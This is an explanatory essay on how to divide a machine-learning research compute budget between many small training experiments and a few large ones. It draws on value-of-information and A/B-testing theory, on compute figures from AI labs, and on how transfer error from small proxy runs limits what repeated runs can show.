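# How many machine learning experiments to run, and how large, when small runs can mislead

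## What is the choice between many small runs and a few large ones?

A training experiment is a training run done to learn something rather than to produce a model for use. The researcher trains a neural network, changes one part of the setup, trains it again and compares the results. Developers of large language models (systems that learn from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) may run a hundred or more such experiments before they start the final training run, which produces the model they release. They can use their limited computing power for many runs of small models, which each need little of it but may mislead them about large models, or for a few runs of models close to the size they care about.

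Researchers vary the data (which documents, in what proportions), the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network as it learns) and the training method, including hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size. Theory seldom settles these choices in advance. For example, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to how it built its model SmolLM3, reports that, contrary to what one would expect, training on scientific papers generally doesn't improve models and can even harm small ones.

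SmolLM3 has three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. To test an idea for it, the team usually ran an ablation, which meant training a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens with one thing changed and everything else held constant. Each ablation took eight Nvidia H100 GPUs about a day and a half, or about 288 GPU-hours. The final run took 276,480 GPU-hours, so one full-size test would have used as much GPU time as 960 ablations.

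Full-size tests are even less practical at frontier scale, the compute of the largest models of the day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, which is between 86 million and nearly 400 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the going rate, OpenAI's entire research and development compute bill for 2024, about $5 billion, would have paid for about six to thirty such runs. Researchers with hundreds of ideas can't test them all at that scale, so they rely on proxy runs, which are smaller runs whose results guide a decision at a larger scale.

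Call the experiment budget B: the compute available for research runs over some period, leaving out the final run. If each experiment uses an amount of compute s, the number of experiments n obeys

B = n × s.

When runs differ in size, B is the total compute they use. Repeats of old experiments and second attempts at finding a good learning rate count towards n like any other run. Hugging Face spent 115,200 GPU-hours on ablations for SmolLM3. That was enough for 400 of its standard one-billion-parameter tests, about 60 runs of the full three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (a larger format the team also used), or less than half of one full-length run. The team actually ran a little over 100 experiments of mixed sizes.

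### What a run costs

The standard estimate of training compute is c = 6pd, where c is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform, p is the number of parameters, and d is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six. By this estimate, SmolLM3's final run needed about 730 times the compute of a standard ablation. The ratio in GPU-hours is 960, though the figure for the final run includes some downtime.

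Training compute grows faster than model size because developers normally increase the data along with the model. A large network trained on too little text wastes much of its capacity, and since 2022 most researchers have accepted that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. If the number of tokens d is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters p, then the compute c is proportional to p², so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

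In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this to work out how many small runs take the same compute as one large run. They trained small language models on 32 tokens per parameter, so the compute for a model with p parameters is 6 × p × 32p, or 192p². One run at a billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The ratios are whole numbers because the model sizes are powers of two. The 134-million model is an eighth of the size of the largest, so it takes 1/64 of the compute.

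| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute per run (FLOP) | Runs for the price of one at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 34 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 134 million | 4.3 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 64 |
| 34 million | 1.1 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,024 |
| 4 million | 134 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 65,536 |

Small runs take so little compute that a researcher can do many of them. Lourie and colleagues used 1,535 runs at three sizes to compare two ways of placing a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals in a manageable range. Together, these runs took less compute than five runs at a billion parameters.

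Compute falls with the square of the reduction only when model and data shrink by the same factor. If a researcher keeps the model at full size and cuts only the tokens, compute falls in direct proportion. Training SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion takes 1/110 of the compute. This preserves the architecture, but the savings are limited when the model is enormous. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, but only the 32 billion active for any one token count toward training compute. Moonshot ran some of its ablations on a model with half a billion active parameters, 64 times fewer. If it also cut the tokens by a factor of 64, each of those runs took about a four-thousandth of the compute of a full one.

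### Two ways for a small run to fail

Sampling noise is variation between repeats of the same experiment, and averaging over many repeats reduces it. In machine learning, it comes from the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the training data and the finite number of test questions. To save time, Hugging Face scored its small ablations on only 1,000 questions per benchmark. For a model that gets half of them right, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to hide a real gain of one point.

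Transfer error is the gap between an idea's true effect at small scale and its true effect at frontier scale. Repeating small runs doesn't reduce it. Similarly, a cake recipe that works in a small tin may leave the middle raw when a baker multiplies everything by ten, and baking the small cake fifty more times would only confirm that the recipe works at that size.

In symbols, or nearly so:

measured gain = gain at frontier scale + transfer error + noise.

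If the noise in one run has standard deviation η, averaging over r repeats cuts it to η/√r but leaves the transfer error unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single run then typically misses the frontier-scale gain by about 1.4 points. Averaging four repeats reduces the typical miss to about 1.1 points. Another 96 repeats reduce it only to about 1.0, and more can't bring it below that because the transfer error remains.

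Hugging Face met both problems. It dropped one benchmark as too noisy, and it warns that promising results from small ablations sometimes fail to carry over to larger models. Under its working rule, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out with confidence, while a change that helps one needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. The first half of that rule looks too confident, because the company also notes that scientific papers in the training data do the most damage in small models, so a small test would exaggerate their harm.

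It can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. Lourie and colleagues argue that much of the bad reputation of small experiments comes from poor tuning. When they drew hyperparameters at random, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of how well the model predicts text) of the best achievable result at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who compares two tiny models after trying only a few settings on each will therefore probably be comparing badly tuned models and learn little about either. With 4 or 16 settings per size, the team could not make out a scaling law, the regular curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size and data, but they got an accurate one with 256.

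So more small runs can reduce some of what looks like transfer error. The evidence comes from models of up to 268 million parameters, far below frontier scale, and from experiments that changed the model while holding the data fixed. Lourie and colleagues expect experiments on data to need different techniques.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Most of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development does not go into training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock market filings revealed their spending, the estimates were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai), over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. R&D compute spending ranged from $141 million at MiniMax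 to $5 billion at OpenAI.

The remainder, between 77% and 90%, is an upper limit on the share of spending that went to experiments, because it also covers synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and models that the companies trained but never released. Chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or after a crash, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The individual estimates are also uncertain. MiniMax's share for final runs drops to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute is largely a guess. OpenAI's depends on how a research expense is spread over several years, but if that expense had been half of what Epoch AI assumed, the share of final runs would rise only to about 12%.

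More recent figures are coarser. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI laboratories, partly because testing whether an algorithm scales requires so much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. The research and development figures for both companies include final runs as well as experiments. Better figures may come, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*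 proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

SmolLM3 is an exception. Its final run took 63% of its GPU-hours, and ablations, debugging and a restart took the other 37%. Hugging Face was building on a recipe that it and others had already tested. A company at the frontier has nobody to copy, which would explain why it uses a larger share of its compute for exploration. But Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai, which is well behind the frontier, divides its compute in much the same proportions as OpenAI.

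### Why automated researchers sharpen the question

An experiment needs compute and someone to come up with the idea, write the code, watch the run and interpret the result. For most of the field's history, that human work was slow enough to limit the number of experiments. AI agents are now greatly reducing the human effort required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As recently as May, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase. People still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, an agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments with little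 human help, by March 2028.

Compute does not grow that fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reported that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. A company also cannot simply buy more compute whenever its agents could use it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, some of it starting as late as 2031, in a market that its prospectus calls "intensely competitive". Budgets do grow, and Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the models that the experiments are meant to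 inform grow too, and over a month or a quarter B is close to fixed.

An episode at OpenAI suggests how closely runs compete for compute. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* similarly expected the running time of experiments to be the main limit on how far automated researchers could speed up their field.

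A hypothetical group has enough compute to run 50 experiments a month on models with a billion parameters. Automated researchers then raise its supply of plausible ideas to 5,000. To test them all, the group would have to cut the compute of each run by a factor of 100, which under the square rule means using models with 100 million parameters. If it stays at a billion, it leaves 99% of the ideas untested. Smaller runs are better only while each unit of compute still yields as much useful information as before. Below some run size, the efficient size s*, it yields less.

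## When is one larger experiment worth more than several smaller ones?

A run wastes compute if it is so noisy that its result almost never changes what the researcher does next. Economists have worked out when this happens in A/B tests, where a company gives some of its users a new version of a product and compares them with the rest. A company has a limited number of users, so it also has to choose between many small tests and a few large ones.

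The theory leaves out transfer error by assuming that small tests are noisy but unbiased. Under that assumption, a larger test only reduces the noise, as repeating a training run does.

The value of a run, v(s), is the expected improvement in the decision that follows it. Suppose a researcher's best guess of an idea's gain is μ. With no run, they adopt the idea if μ is positive and otherwise keep the current recipe, which counts as zero. With a run of size s, they revise the guess and adopt the idea if the revised guess is positive. So

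v(s) = E[max(revised guess, 0)] − max(μ, 0),

where E is the average over everything the run might show. A run that only confirms what the researcher would have done anyway adds nothing.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the intuition. Each action is best for a range of beliefs, and weak evidence leaves a belief inside the range where it started. If a researcher is fairly sure that an idea is bad, a slightly encouraging result makes them slightly less sure, but they still reject it.

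Information can't have negative value to someone free to ignore it. So if the first small amount is worth nothing and a large amount is worth something, v(s) must start flat and then curve upwards. Over that stretch, doubling the size of a run more than doubles its value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists among the consequences that nobody buys information in small quantities and that people tend to specialise in producing it.

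The 1984 proof assumes a finite number of possible truths and possible results. It also assumes that the probability of each result changes smoothly as the experiment grows from zero size, and that the best action settles on a single default as the information shrinks to zero. Chade and Schlee show how the conclusion can fail without these conditions. If two actions are exactly tied beforehand, even a faint signal can break the tie, so even a very small amount of information is useful. The conclusion can also fail when a tiny experiment has a small chance of a conclusive result. For example, if doubling the effort doubles that chance, value can rise in proportion to effort from the start. Chade and Schlee still conclude that increasing returns are difficult to rule out in any fairly general model.

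De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition under which the first small amount of information has no value, whatever the decision-maker wants. The condition depends only on the experiment. When it fails, the first small amount of information has value for some decision.

Whitmeyer's own result depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far an experiment moves beliefs on average, and he lets the decision-maker pick the most useful experiment of each size. Under these assumptions, information never has increasing returns, and even the smallest amount has some value. The proof relies on mixing experiments. Someone limited to a tenth of a useful experiment can run the whole experiment with probability one tenth and otherwise do nothing, which gives a tenth of the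 value on average. A research group with many ideas doesn't need to randomize, because it can test a tenth of its ideas properly and skip the rest.

### The value of a run when idea quality follows a bell curve

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, worked out v(s) exactly for the case in which the true gains of ideas follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ω. A run of size 1 measures an idea's gain with noise of standard deviation η, and a run of size s measures it with noise of standard deviation η/√s.

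After the run, the researcher's best guess is a weighted average of the measured gain and μ. The weight on the measurement is

θ = ω² / (ω² + η²/s),

which is near 0 for a tiny run and near 1 for a huge one. The best guess is positive when the measured gain exceeds −μη²/(ω²s). If μ is negative, this bar is very high for small runs and falls as they get larger.

Before the run, nobody knows what the revised guess will be, but it has mean μ and standard deviation u = ω√θ. Call u the swing, since it describes how far a run of that size typically moves the researcher's opinion. Averaging over the outcomes gives

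v(s) = u·φ(μ/u) − |μ|·Φ(−|μ|/u),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The formula depends only on the size of μ. A researcher who expects to adopt everything is as hard to budge as one who expects to reject everything.

Unless μ is exactly zero, v(s) is convex at first (each extra unit of compute adds more than the one before) and then concave (each adds less). The changeover, or inflection point, is at

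ŝ = (η²/8ω²) × (m² − 1 + √(m⁴ + 14m² + 1)), where m = μ/ω.

Azevedo and colleagues illustrate this with a retailer that has 1,000 business units and measures gains in percentage points of revenue. They set μ = −5, ω = 5 and η = 30, so the average idea loses five points and about one in six produces a gain. Here m = −1, and the inflection point is (36/8) × 4 = 18 units.

If the firm tests the idea on one unit, it should adopt the idea only if the measured gain exceeds 180 points, which has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The threshold falls to 18 points for a test on 10 units and to 1.8 points for a test on 100.

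### How large should each run be?

A group with more ideas than it can test should get as much value as possible from each unit of compute, so it should choose the size that maximises v(s)/s. The slope of v(s)/s is [s·v′(s) − v(s)]/s², where v′(s) is the value of one more unit. Setting this to zero gives the efficient size s*:

v′(s*) = v(s*)/s*.

Enlarging a run raises its average value per unit as long as the next unit adds more than the average so far. Once the next unit adds less, the compute would do more good on another idea. The efficient size is therefore above the inflection point. In the retailer's case, an extra unit is worth most at 18, but the average is still lower there because the early units are worth almost nothing, so enlarging the run further still raises it.

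With the retailer's numbers, s* is about 37.5. A run of that size has a value of 0.131, or 0.0035 per unit, and one more unit would also add 0.0035. The noise in such a run is 4.9 points, almost the same as the spread of idea quality. The two are this close only when m = −1, but in general s* equals η²/ω² times a number that depends only on m. So if runs become twice as noisy and nothing else changes, each should use four times as much compute.

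Suppose a group has a budget B of 1,000 units, the retailer's values for μ, ω and η, and unlimited ideas. The table shows what it gets from dividing the budget in different ways. The last column is for a group whose average idea is neutral.

| Runs | Size of each | Measured gain needed to adopt (μ = −5) | Share of ideas adopted (μ = −5) | Total value (μ = −5) | Total value (μ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
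| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 12% | 2.6 | 17 |
| 26 | 38 | 4.7 | 8% | 3.5 | 37 |
| 50 | 20 | 9 | 5% | 2.9 | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 1.6% | 1.3 | 93 |
| 200 | 5 | 36 | 0.2% | 0.21 | 139 |

With μ = −5, the best plan is 26 or 27 runs. About two of the ideas pass, and each adds about 1.6 points on average. A single huge run measures one idea almost perfectly, but that idea is probably bad. With 200 tiny runs, the threshold is so high that about two-thirds of the time no idea passes, and the group has then used its whole budget without changing its recipe.

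Making runs too large is safer than making them too small. Runs 7.5 times the efficient size still achieve about 35% of the best total, while runs 7.5 times too small achieve 6%.

Researchers usually size a test with a power calculation, which gives a very different size. It finds how much data they need for, say, an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect they care about. For the retailer, with a minimum effect of 2.5 points, Azevedo and colleagues get about 890 units. A group with a budget of 1,000 units would use nearly all of it on one idea and get about a ninth of the value it could have had. The power calculation doesn't account for the other ideas that could use the compute, or for how good ideas usually are. With other numbers, it could give a size that is too small instead of too large.

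The usual threshold for adopting an idea, statistical significance at the 5% level, doesn't suit this problem either. It requires a measured gain of at least 1.645 times the noise, but at the efficient size in the example, the best threshold is just under 1 times the noise. A group that used the stricter threshold would lose more than a quarter of the value.

### How many runs a budget supports

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, turned this into a theorem about whole research programmes. Suppose a group has I ideas, all drawn from the same bell curve with a mean of zero or less, and divides its budget equally among the ones it tests. The best number of tests is

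- 1, if B is smaller than s*;
- B/s*, if B is between s* and I × s*;
- I, meaning all of them, if B is larger than I × s*.

With 100 ideas and an s* of 37.5, a group with a budget of 20 should put everything into one test. With a budget of 1,000, it should run 26 or 27 tests and leave the other ideas untested. It should test all 100 ideas only if its budget is above 3,750, and then use any further compute to make every test larger.

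In the middle case, total value is B × v(s*)/s*, so doubling the budget doubles the value, but more ideas of the same quality add nothing. B/s* is therefore the saturation number, and it also limits how many researchers can be useful on a given budget. The proof assumes only that v(s) is convex and then concave, so the theorem also covers other distributions that give v(s) this shape.

In this model, better ideas always help, but more ideas may not. If the average idea in the example loses 2.5 points instead of 5, s* falls to about 14. The budget is then enough for 72 runs, and their total value rises from 3.5 to about 17. Without better ideas, the group would need five times as much compute for the same increase. If the average idea loses 10 points, s* rises to about 105, and the budget is enough for only nine or ten runs, worth 0.14 in total. So a group with weak ideas should run fewer,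 larger tests, and it would probably gain more by filtering its ideas before testing them.

### When many small runs win

If μ is zero, the researcher has no default to overcome. This is the tie that Chade and Schlee describe, and any evidence can break it. The inflection point is then zero, so v(s) is concave from the start. For very small runs, v(s) is proportional to √s, so splitting every run into four doubles the total value. In the last column of the table, 200 tiny runs are worth about 70 times as much as one big one. With unlimited ideas and no other overhead, smaller runs are always better, so there is no best size.

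That result is absurd if taken literally, because it assumes that a run can be arbitrarily small and that changing the recipe on weak evidence does no harm. Adding a small fixed overhead to each run is enough to give a sensible answer. If each run in the example also uses 10 units of compute for set-up, such as finding a workable learning rate, the best plan with μ = 0 is about 58 runs of size 7, not counting the set-up. With μ = −5, the same overhead raises the best size from 38 to about 48 and cuts the number of runs to 17.

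The other case for small runs depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. A bell curve has thin tails, so an idea five or six standard deviations better than average almost never turns up. In some fields, though, most ideas do almost nothing and a few have enormous effects. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that when such outliers account for enough of the gains, a company should try more ideas in smaller tests.

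Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an earlier draft of the same work, explain where the line falls. Suppose that for large gains x, the chance that an idea beats x shrinks like x^(−α). The number α is the tail coefficient, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. A company that tests many ideas cheaply could adopt only those whose measured gain is at least five times the noise. It would then catch nearly every idea whose true gain is more than seven times the noise, or 7η/√s. Adding up the gains of all ideas beyond that point gives

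v(s) ∝ (7η/√s)^(−(α−1)) ∝ s^((α−1)/2).

If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so the first small amount of compute is worth the most and returns diminish from there. If α is above 3, the first small amount is worth nothing, as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. The full proof applies even when the average idea is harmful. A huge success is obvious even in a noisy test. Larger tests mostly help to find modest successes, which add little to the total when tails are fat.

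The team estimated α from 1,466 tests, averaging about 20 million users each, on Microsoft's search engine Bing. For the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was 1.15. A test with one million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%, provided the extra ideas were as good as the others. This is close to the result from the formula above, in which the total value of n runs sharing a fixed budget grows like n^((3−α)/2).

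But the answer depended on the measure. Bing's four short-run measures had tail coefficients between 0.84 and 1.32, while its two long-run measures of user engagement had coefficients of about 4 and 3.8, on the other side of the threshold. Engineers considered the long-run measures more important but found them very hard to improve. So the same company should run small tests to improve the success rate and large ones to improve engagement, although the long-run estimates are less certain because the effects are small compared with the noise.

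### What Netflix found, and what costs change

Sudijono and colleagues applied the theory to three programmes of tests at Netflix, where the effects of ideas averaged close to zero but varied substantially. Netflix was using several million units for each test, based on power calculations. With 250 million units to allocate and no cost per test, they found that the company should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it did. This result does not depend on fat tails, because they fitted bell curves to the effects.

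This is consistent with the advice to run big tests when tails are thin. Even then, the theorem puts the best number of tests at B/s*, which is very large when the budget is very large and the average idea has almost no effect. Running a few big experiments is good advice only for a group whose budget is small compared with s*. Netflix was far from the point where testing more ideas would stop helping.

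They also found that the best p-value threshold for adopting an idea was nearly 0.5, much looser than the usual 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this good if the idea had no effect. In a simulation, insisting on 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the returns.

The case for running more tests is weaker once costs are included. When Sudijono and colleagues added a fixed cost per test, at three levels, the best number of tests fell but was still several times to orders of magnitude above Netflix's practice. Adopting an idea can also be costly. The 0.05 threshold would be right for one of the programmes if each adopted idea cost about nine times as much as the average idea loses, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers. They consider this realistic for only some ideas. Companies also find such costs hard to measure, since each adopted change complicates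 the product and makes the next change harder.

Their analysis also assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones. They acknowledge that quality might fall if a company tested ten times as many. In the worked example, a drop in μ from −2.5 to −5 would eliminate four-fifths of the value.

Sometimes a group can use only one of the ideas it tests. A model has one optimiser, for example, so the gains from ten good optimisers don't add up. Sudijono and colleagues find that the best number of tests is much smaller in this case. With too few tests, the group misses the best ideas, and with too many, the idea that scores highest is mostly lucky. In the example with μ = 0, where any number of tiny runs was worthwhile, being able to use only one idea cuts the best number to about two dozen. Those runs yield a gain of about 7 points, compared with 4.8 from 200 runs.

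The person who proposes an idea may also prefer a different test size from the one that is best for the company. Every researcher has some reason to ask for a bigger run, because the bar for adoption falls as tests get larger. Sudijono and colleagues think this incentive is weak at Netflix, because beyond a certain size, a larger test barely raises the chance of passing. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies the related problem of how to pay an agent based on noisy results when the agent decides whether to run a costly test.

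### Which case do machine learning ideas resemble?

Most proposed changes to a well-tuned training recipe probably make it slightly worse, because earlier researchers have already found the easy improvements and chose the remaining settings because they worked together. Sudijono and colleagues consider a zero or negative average (μ) realistic for mature programmes because the easy improvements are gone. Hugging Face leaves its recipe alone until tests show that a change helps, which also fits a negative μ. If μ is negative and idea quality follows a bell curve, there is an efficient test size, and a group can easily run tests that are too small. In a new area with no settled recipe, μ may be close to zero, and quick, rough tests make more sense.

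The gains from machine learning ideas may also have fat tails. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was worth far more than most changes that researchers have tried since. If α is below 3, several small tests are worth more than one large one, even when the average idea is harmful. But we can't establish the value of α from a few famous successes, because nobody remembers the thousands of ordinary ideas they should be compared with. The tail also depends on how gains are measured, as it did at Bing. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, which cuts off the tail, while the compute an idea saves has no obvious ceiling.

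A research group could use its own records to find out whether the gains from its ideas have fat tails. It would need the measured gain, size and noise of every past experiment, including the failures, all on the same measure. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes how to estimate the distribution of true gains from such records, and reports that researchers have found fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well as at Bing. One method splits each test into two random halves and uses the result of one half to predict the other. In machine learning, two runs of each experiment with different random seeds could replace the two halves. If idea quality follows a bell curve, all gains should shrink toward the average by the same proportion in the second run. If the tails are fat, small gains should mostly vanish while the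 largest shrink little.

Even a rough estimate of the spread would help. Suppose a standard ablation has noise of 1 point, and ideas have a mean of −0.5 points and a spread of 0.5. Then η²/ω² is 4 and s* is about 4.2 ablations, so the group should run each idea about four times and test a quarter as many ideas. If the noise were only a quarter of a point, a standard ablation would be about four times larger than necessary.

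The same plan can work well for both estimating the spread and finding good ideas. According to Sudijono and colleagues' formula, a group estimates the spread most precisely when each test has size η²/ω². In the example with a budget of 1,000, that means about 28 runs of size 36, which is almost exactly the plan that yields the most value.

The tail is harder to estimate, because it depends on a handful of extreme results. The slightly more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3 would probably contain too few. Bugs can also produce extreme results, and a few faulty tests can make a thin tail look fat, so Azevedo and colleagues discarded many Bing tests. Failed training runs can mislead in a similar way. A change that makes training collapse produces a huge negative outlier, but spotting it is worth little to a group that would have rejected the change anyway. If μ is negative, the case for many small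 runs depends on the tail of large improvements, so the group should estimate that tail separately.

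## What changes when a small run measures the wrong thing?

Small training runs have transfer error as well as noise. We can account for this with only one change to the theory of A/B tests, because a run's size affects the formula for the run's value through a single number.

### Run size matters only through validity

That number is the validity, ρ(s): the correlation, across ideas, between the result of a run of size s and the idea's gain at frontier scale. In the unbiased case, the measured gain is the true gain plus noise. True gains have standard deviation ω and measured gains have standard deviation √(ω² + η²/s), so the correlation between them is

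ρ(s) = ω / √(ω² + η²/s).

This is the square root of θ, the weight that the researcher puts on the measurement. The swing u, or how far a run typically moves the researcher's opinion, was ω√θ, so it equals ω × ρ(s). It also appears in the version of the formula that Sudijono and colleagues use, as ω² divided by the standard deviation of the measured gains. The value of a run is therefore

v(s) = ωρ(s)·φ(μ/ωρ(s)) − |μ|·Φ(−|μ|/ωρ(s)),

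and s appears only inside ρ(s).

Azevedo and colleagues and Sudijono's team both assume that a test measures the right thing, so the derivation here is new, though it starts from their formula. Suppose that small-run results and frontier gains follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ(s), and that the researcher knows its averages and spreads. A result one standard deviation above average then raises the estimate of the frontier gain by ωρ(s). This holds whether the correlation is below 1 because of noise, transfer error or both, so the formula still applies. To cover misleading small runs, we only have to replace the noise formula for ρ(s) with one that levels off below 1.

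A test can lose most of its value if it measures something only partly correlated with the gain that matters. In the retailer example, where the average idea loses five points and the spread is also five, a perfect test of one idea is worth 0.42 points. Suppose, for illustration, that the test instead measures something with a correlation of only 0.5 with that gain. Even with no noise, it is then worth only 0.021 points, about a twentieth as much. If the average idea were neutral, the value would only halve. The loss is larger when most ideas are bad because adopting one then takes strong evidence, which a weakly correlated measure seldom provides.

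A researcher who ignores the transfer error would do better to run no tests. Suppose gains in the small test have the same average and spread as gains at full scale. If the researcher adopts every idea with a positive result, about 16% of ideas pass, and they lose an average of 1.2 points each at full scale. The right threshold is a measured gain of five points, which 2.3% of ideas reach. Hugging Face protects against this mistake by retesting promising changes on a model closer to the final one.

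Transfer error also changes the efficient size s*. If the ceiling is 0.5 for tests of every size, s* rises from about 38 units to about 105, exactly as it would if the average idea were twice as bad. The maximum yield from a budget of 1,000 units then falls from 3.5 points to 0.07.

### Why repeats stop helping

Technology companies have a similar problem when they care about a slow outcome, such as whether users are still around next year, and have to judge a new feature by a quick one. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, split the validity of a quick measure into two parts. For training runs, their formula becomes

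ρ = transfer correlation × √reliability.

The transfer correlation is the correlation between the true effects of ideas at small scale and at frontier scale. Reliability is the share of the variation in small-run results that comes from real differences between ideas at that scale; the rest is noise. Repeating small runs brings reliability closer to 1 but doesn't change the transfer correlation.

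Suppose the transfer correlation is 0.5 and a single run has a reliability of 0.8. Validity is then 0.5 × √0.8, or 0.45. Averaging ten repeats raises reliability to (10 × 0.8)/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 0.98, but raises validity only to 0.49. No number of repeats can raise it above 0.5, the transfer correlation. If the same compute were used for one run ten times larger, with a transfer correlation of 0.8 and the same reliability, validity would be 0.72.

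Repeating the small run is better when noise is the main problem. If a single run of either size had a reliability of only 0.01, ten small runs would have a validity of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the one larger run.

*When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) finds the same division in pilot trials, the small studies used to decide whether a treatment gets a larger trial. It proves that a pilot with a very large budget should recruit people who match the target population. If they don't match, even a pilot with no noise will sometimes lead to approving a treatment that harms the population or rejecting one that helps it. But when the budget is small enough, the best pilot recruits from a single group. If the expected effect is zero in every group, the best group is the one with the highest ratio of predictiveness to the square root of its cost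 per person, so a group that costs four times as much per person has to be twice as predictive to be an equally good choice.

By the same arithmetic, when noise is much larger than all other variation, one run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the transfer correlation of a small run to beat 100 repeats of that small run. This is impossible if the small run's transfer correlation is above 0.1, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. As the budget for each idea grows, transfer correlation matters more relative to noise.

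The best way to recruit for a pilot can change at ordinary sample sizes. Li and colleagues simulated a pilot for a school programme that teaches a growth mindset, using assumptions based on real education trials. Recruiting only from the schools where the researchers expected the largest effect worked best with fewer than 323 students. A representative sample worked better than this approach with more than 823.

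What to measure also depends on noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three quick metrics into one score and found that the best weights favoured steadier metrics in small experiments and, in large ones, noisier metrics that followed the long-term outcome more closely. A research group might similarly use a smooth measure such as prediction error for single small runs and move to a noisier but more relevant benchmark when it can average over many runs.

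### Which errors change the ranking

A bias that shifts every option's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. If every option, including the current recipe, scores ten points lower in a small model, the differences between them stay the same. If every new idea looks one point better in a small model than it will in a large one, the new ideas still rank in the right order. The researcher can ignore that extra point when choosing the best idea, but has to account for it when deciding whether to adopt that idea. Validity is a correlation, so adding the same amount to every result leaves it unchanged.

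A small run can rank ideas wrongly when it shifts their gains by different amounts. If three ideas gain 2, 1 and 0 points at frontier scale and a small run adds 1 point to each, it shows gains of 3, 2 and 1, and the ranking stays the same. If the shifts are −1, +1 and 0 instead, the small run shows gains of 1, 2 and 0, and the second-best idea comes first. Hugging Face's observation that scientific papers do the most damage in small models is an example of an uneven shift, because it puts only one kind of data at a disadvantage.

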